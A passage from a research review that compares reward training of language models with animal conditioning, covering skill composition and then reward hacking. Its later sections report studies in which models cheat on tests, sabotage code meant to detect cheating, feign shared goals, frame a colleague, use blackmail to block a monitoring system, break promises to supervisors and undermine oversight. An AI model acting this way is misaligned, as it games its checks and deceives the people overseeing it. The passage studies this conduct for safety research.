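A growing gap shows that the gain from reward training was too large for the starting model to match with any practical number of attempts, but it does not prove that the solutions were absent before. If training raised a model's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 100, its advantage over the starting model would grow from about 1 percentage point on one attempt to about 90 points over 1,024.

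The training also helped with Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent in a model that had learned the basics by imitation, while a model without them failed completely. Epstein's pigeons combined their skills without ever earning food for it, but this model needed rewards for some combinations before it made others.

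In other experiments too, rewarding skills one at a time was often not enough to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), rewarding separate mathematical skills greatly improved them, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. By contrast, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

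In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve each part of a chain of algebra problems, but rewards for chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had already learned from some two-part examples. The paper says this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues began with two-rule problems, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas a model that has never linked two parts will hardly ever link three. Another, suggested by Abdulsalam and colleagues, is that Yuan's model may have learned something about combining functions from its original training text.

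Some of the gain may also come from handling longer problems. Park, Kaur and Arora say in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that people often confuse this with combining skills in new ways. Applying four rules instead of two is mostly repeating the same kind of step. The improvement at Countdown is better evidence of a general ability to combine skills, because the rewards had nothing to do with arithmetic.

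### What pretraining has to supply

An experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) explains much of the disagreement between these studies. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then rewarded the models for solving problems of various lengths, and in testing counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

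After reward training, the model solved more problems of the original length on its first attempt, but no more within 128 attempts, much as in the earlier work on school mathematics. Rewarding it for problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally, increased the share it solved within 128 attempts, both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where it had almost always failed. These gains disappeared if the rewarded problems were too easy or too hard.

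This may be because GRPO learns only from groups of answers that contain both successes and failures. With four answers to a group, 87.5 per cent of groups are mixed if the model solves the problem on half its attempts, but only about 8 per cent are mixed if it solves the problem on 2 per cent or 98 per cent of attempts.

In another experiment, the models learned arithmetic in pretraining mostly from problems with one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, and from a few very simple problems with another kind, such as teachers in a school. Reward training then used both kinds. The models failed to apply their skills to the second kind if it had made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining problems, but succeeded at 1 per cent, even on problems with 20 operations.

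The arrangement of the pretraining text can matter too. Abdulsalam and colleagues changed their code-reducing model's pretraining so that string-shortening replacements were just as common but followed one another less often. The model then developed far fewer shortcuts during reward training. Apparently, it had to be pretrained on several reductions in a row before it could learn to do them in one step.

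This is a difficulty for the prediction claim, because two models with the same reward training can end up with different abilities if their pretraining differs slightly.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested whether training a model on logic puzzles would improve its mathematics. The model already knew a good deal of mathematics, but the further training included none. The model first learned from a stronger model's correct puzzle solutions, which raised the share of very hard mathematical problems it solved within 32 attempts from 16 to 23 per cent. Rewards for solving puzzles then raised the share to 29 per cent.

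Reward training made the model carry a line of calculation and checking further, but also made it less likely to change course. In its answers to the mathematical problems, it made tentative guesses 70 per cent less often and abandoned failed approaches 80 per cent less often. Maniparambil and colleagues then gave extra reward for correct puzzle solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reward training. This restored much of the lost behaviour and raised the share of mathematical problems solved to 36 per cent. Like Page and Neuringer's pigeons, the model varied its behaviour more when reward depended on variation.

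They took the gains as evidence that the model could now solve problems it could not solve before. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with 1,024 attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of its attempts has only about a one in four chance of solving it within 32, so some of the gain may come from rare solutions becoming more common. The evidence of transfer is more convincing, since no reward had depended on mathematics.

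A model may also stop using a method that worked in training when the problems get harder. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model an output and the rule for changing strings of digits that had produced it, and asked for two inputs that would give that output. For example, if the rule halves each digit and rounds down, an output of 23 could have come from 46, 47, 56 or 57. A solver can find these by working backwards through the rule or by trying one number after another.

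After reward training, the model worked backwards in 85 per cent of its answers and was right about 90 per cent of the time, even with rules that were not in its training. On three harder sets of problems, it worked backwards in fewer than half of its answers and often tried numbers until it ran out of space. Its accuracy fell to 6 per cent with rules that changed the length of the string.

Pang and Wang then trained another copy of the model partly on rules for which each output has exactly one possible input. These problems were less like the harder tests, which asked for several inputs, but they made working backwards more certain. The new copy worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder problems and solved many more of them. Both copies had done about equally well on the ordinary test, so their scores there did not predict which would do better on harder problems.

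### How rare does a solution have to be?

The two sides have mostly studied different tasks. Yue and colleagues and Du and colleagues used kinds of mathematics that are common in models' training text. Abdulsalam's and Yuan's groups invented tasks and rewarded their models for solving problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue got both results from the same kind of model by changing the problems' difficulty, so the findings do not contradict each other.

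The length of training probably matters too. Du and colleagues found that about 86 per cent of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, when their model was mainly learning the required format. In the letter-code experiment, the shortcuts took thousands of steps to spread. Steps are not equivalent across experiments, but anyone who had stopped the letter-code experiment early would have concluded that reward only made existing behaviour more reliable.

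The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "new". A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and count a solution as already available if the base model finds it within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a way of combining existing abilities that solves problems the model could not solve before. By that definition, a model may gain a new skill even though it could already perform every step. Raising the chance of a solution from one in 100,000 to one in ten changes only how often it appears, but that can determine whether anyone ever sees it. Similarly, without shaping, Skinner's pigeon might have taken weeks to peck the spot on the wall.

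AI systems have also begun to produce mathematical results that no person had found, some with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A model cannot have copied a proof that did not exist, so a correct proof of an open problem is good evidence of novelty, but it does not show what produced the novelty. The text the model learned from, its rewards, a very large number of attempts and the people who chose the problems may each have contributed. To measure the contribution of reward, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems and the same number of attempts, which only the developer can do if the base model has not been released.

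## How rewarded behaviour carries over to new situations in language models

A model in reward training may earn a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend, which engineers call reward hacking. For example, if a programming exercise counts as solved when certain tests pass, the model may write code that stops the tests early and makes them report success, without solving the exercise.

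Reward hacking allows a fairly direct test of the prediction claim. Researchers can reward a model for cheating on exercises, then observe it in situations where nobody has rewarded it for anything similar. In some of these experiments the model also deceived people or sabotaged their work, while in others it only cheated on more exercises.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand conversations in which an assistant cheats at small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem, to get a better mark. They trained several models to imitate the assistant, and the models then cheated at unfamiliar tasks too. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), only some of the models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to marks. However, the models had all learned to cheat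 from examples, so they had no history of reinforcement for cheating.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported an experiment in which they rewarded a model for cheating. They first told the model about a few ways to cheat on programming exercises, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training text. They then rewarded it on exercises from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, in ways the researchers had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

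Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic does not release its models or exercises. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried a version of it at the UK AI Security Institute with four models that anyone can download. For comparison, they gave copies of the models the same reward training with the tricks disabled.

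The models usually learned to cheat, but other misconduct rose less consistently, with most of the increase coming from two tests. In one, the model works for a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. In the other, it can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system to monitor the model. One of the worst models framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials. A second copy, trained the same way but with different random choices, did so in 39 per cent. Both copies gave few bad answers to general questions about their values and goals. The comparison copies of this model had also become slightly more prone to misconduct, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

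Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them about any ways to cheat. The models discovered many and also cheated more on new tasks, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of broader misconduct. The researchers then tried to provoke misconduct by adding a prompt that condemned cheating, since a model that cheated anyway might learn to defy good instructions in general. Cheating fell for a while and then returned, and little else changed.

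Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models did misbehave widely after imitating examples of insecure code, so the models were capable of this. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that Anthropic's invented documents may have taught its model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. They also admit they may not have trained their models for long enough. A reader of their post wrote that several earlier attempts had failed and were never published. If so, the published results make broad misconduct look more common than it is.

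The clearest replication so far is Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming exercises with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat. In the comparison runs, they closed these loopholes. Models that learned to cheat averaged higher scores across ten measures of misconduct, and the scores rose when the cheating began.

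### The same act under a different description

The effect of rewarding an act can depend on what the training prompt says about it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe a method for training on examples that contain unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the test cases. They add an instruction to produce that behaviour during training, then leave it out when people use the model.

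*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the method also reduced the broader misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's reward training. Jose and Stastny told their model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had not learned to cheat. No one could have predicted this result from only a list of which acts earned rewards.

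The comparison is imperfect because a prompt that permits cheating can make a model cheat sooner and so change which answers it learns from. Training by imitation avoids this problem, since researchers can keep the examples fixed and change only the prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) did this and found that the prompts substantially changed which behaviour carried over.

One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions, so training is less likely to turn it into a dishonest assistant. Another is that the prompt works like the light in Skinner's box. A model rewarded for cheating only when the prompt was present may behave badly only when something similar is present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* supports the second explanation, as it found that the unwanted behaviour could still be produced on request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025),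 in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misconduct in models trained on insecure code. The two explanations are compatible, and the results so far do not show how much each contributes.

The method does not always work. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with one model and saw the most misconduct after the prompts that encouraged cheating. However, they had used a penalty for diverging from the original model, and later runs suggested that this penalty itself reduces misconduct, so there may have been little misconduct for a prompt to prevent.

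Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn in advance that cheating was acceptable. Before reward training, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after reward training it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. If the documents had no effect, the four runs that used them would get the four highest scores by chance only once in 126 times.

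The model's statements about reward hacking were therefore a poor predictor of the effects of rewarding it. Documents could still change those effects. After training on a different set, which said that reward hackers tend to judge acts by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat judged acts this way much more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to cheat without those documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but do not easily undo one that the model already has. Their results fit this explanation, though they used only one model and far less text than its original training.

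### What does reward leave behind?

A model that was rewarded for cheating might have begun to pursue reward for its own sake, by working out what its grader will reward and doing that. It might instead have acquired many separate tendencies, each tied to situations like those in which it was rewarded. Or the character it presents might have changed, so that it behaves elsewhere as a dishonest assistant would.

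In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argued that a machine trained with rewards need not come to pursue reward. He imagined a machine that had been rewarded for picking up rubbish and then learned that pressing a button would also deliver reward. Pressing the button would make the machine more likely to press it again, but he argued that it would have no reason to press it the first time, because its past rewards had strengthened the processes that led it to pick up rubbish, not a desire for reward. Turner's view resembles Thorndike's, in which success strengthens whatever led to it.

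According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that many learning algorithms do aim at reward. An algorithm that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward clearly does. Language models are harder to classify, because training favours any process that leads to high scores, whether or not it involves thinking about the score. A similar difficulty arises with animals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx points out that theorists want an animal's reward to be both a simple inborn learning signal and something the animal is trying to achieve.

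If a model pursues reward, its behaviour should change when it learns that the grader prefers something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. They included the leadership because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it.

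They measured how far the model followed the grader by

Δ = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it, and *p*₂ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the grader wants the opposite. Unlike a simple difference in percentages, this measure can keep growing when one of the rates is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

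Højmark and colleagues tested honesty in versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a period of reward training without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task that was hard to finish without it. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. By the formula above, Δ was about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

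Across 14 programming tests, the gap grew in later versions when the documents set the grader against someone else, but changed little when they set other parties against each other, such as users against the company's leadership. This suggests that reward training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than simply more easily influenced by documents.

The method resembles outcome devaluation, except that it changes the model's beliefs about its grader rather than the value of a food. Adams's rats became less sensitive to the value of their food after long training, whereas o3 became more sensitive to its grader's preferences. An account based only on separate habits would not have predicted the o3 result.

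However, a model that follows a grader it knows about may not go looking for rewards. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS 120b that had already been trained in reward hacking, the grader's preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Yudelson and Ivanov's version of the same model often ignored easy opportunities to cheat. In a maze task, for instance, their models could have found the file that calculated the score, but they seldom looked. When they did look, they exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had learned a collection of tricks with only a slight general drive to use them, which is closer to Turner's view.

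If training changes a model's character, the change should appear even when no grader is present. It should also depend on whether the training prompt makes cheating look dishonest or obedient, since dishonesty and obedience imply different characters. The broad misconduct in Anthropic's experiment and the benefit of prompts that permit cheating both support this account. The near-zero scores in Yudelson and Ivanov's tests count against it as a general rule.

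Some results fall in between. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat scored zero on the paper's main test of misconduct, but both lied about using tools and undermined human oversight more often. A comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post quotes similar observations from OpenAI of a model that appeared to pursue reward and behaved badly without ever adopting an openly malicious character.

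The accounts may each be right about different models or different stages of training. To tell them apart, researchers would need to run at least three variations of one experiment: removing the grader, changing what the model believes the grader wants, and changing how the prompt describes the act. No study has yet run all three on models with the same reward history.

### The same rewards, with and without control

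A count of rewards is also incomplete without a record of what the rewards depended on. In an experiment in the 1960s, one dog of each pair could end shocks by pressing a panel with its head. The other dog received the same shocks, but pressing its own panel had no effect. Psychologists call this second dog yoked, because the first dog's actions determined what happened to it. The next day, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape from shocks that they could now avoid.

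Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated this design with pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Schulz then trained both copies on a similar game with different symbols and measured how quickly each improved.

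The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. Their expected reward, averaged over the new training, rose by 0.04 more than that of the yoked copies. Neither copy had been specially rewarded for giving the same symbol twice. When that was the correct answer, the copies that had had control started behind their partners but overtook them within four training steps. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as slowly as the yoked ones. Control had therefore helped learning more than lack of control had harmed it, unlike in the dogs.

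Control had also changed what the copies practised. The copies in control chose the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of their 4,096 games, while the yoked copies chose it in only 634. When Schulz trained further copies to imitate the first group's choices without the individual rewards, these copies gained most of the advantage.

Schulz removed this difference in a second experiment by writing the answers in advance, so both copies trained on the same answers in the same order and received two rewards in every group of eight games. The rewards always followed B then A for one copy and came at random for the other. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, with an average lead of 8.7 percentage points over the early part of training.

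This is strong evidence that the link between answers and rewards has an effect of its own. But Schulz points out that the cause may be any training that pushes a model consistently in one direction, which random rewards do not do. The models were also small and the games artificial. The experiment concerns how fast a model learns something new, not whether it will cheat or lie. The result still makes predicting behaviour harder, because two models can perform about equally well and then respond differently to what happens next, as did Skinner's birds, which pecked at similar rates until their food stopped.

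### Cheating outside controlled experiments

Testers have also seen finished models cheat. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported its findings in June 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model used some of its intermediate answers to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had examined with the same software.

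In July 2026, during a security test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This looks like the pursuit of reward, but the agents, faced with a test, could also have been repeating a tactic that had worked before, or showing a more general willingness to break rules.

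Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who sees only the discount cannot tell which negotiator used which method. A transcript can show that a model cheated, but not which part of its training made cheating likely. Models can also think about a grader without writing about it, so their written reasoning is not enough to identify the cause.

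Outsiders cannot trace such conduct to particular rewards because they have neither the developer's training records nor a copy of the model that had the same training without those rewards. The cheating might not have begun with rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when a model learned to cheat before reward training, rewards greatly increased the cheating, which then spread to new kinds of task. An observer who saw only the finished model might think the rewards had started the cheating when they had only increased it.

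Comparisons between companies' models do not solve this problem, because the models differ in their training text, prompts, safety training and many other ways besides their rewards. METR's observations are important evidence that models cheat outside deliberately rigged exercises, but they cannot show that a specific reward caused the cheating.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

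Language models, unlike rats, learn from text that describes anxiety and helplessness, so a model that seems anxious or helpless may only be reproducing those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) make this point in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* For example, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading a story about a traumatic event, but it may only have predicted how a person would answer after such an experience. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation.

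The same doubt applies to a model that starts lying after being rewarded for cheating. Its training text may already have taught it that people who cheat also lie, in which case the rewards may have prompted it to act out an association it already had. In 2025 Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as either often or never reward hacking. The documents discussed reward hacking in general terms, yet they could make a model more or less likely to do it, whereas a pigeon's behaviour can't be changed by written descriptions.

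Hunger has no obvious counterpart in language models either. A model does not consume its reward, and the score need not appear in anything it reads. Researchers can test whether a rat is working for food by feeding it until it is full. They cannot do this with a model, so Højmark and colleagues had to change the model's beliefs instead to test whether it works for reward.

Researchers can copy a language model exactly, which they could never do with an animal. The two dogs in a yoked pair already differed before the first shock, which could bias the result. Two copies of a model start out identical, and a third can preserve the model as it was before training. But a company can also run thousands of copies of one finished model, and because they all share the same reward history, cheating by a thousand copies is much weaker evidence of a general law than a consistent result from a thousand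 separately trained rats.

Models respond to the wording of a prompt, which makes them more like Skinner's rule-following people than his pigeons. Tan and colleagues found that training prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented nearly all the misconduct caused by learning from insecure code, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" prevented somewhat less. As with Chomsky's new sentences, nobody has a measure of similarity that would have predicted which word would work better.
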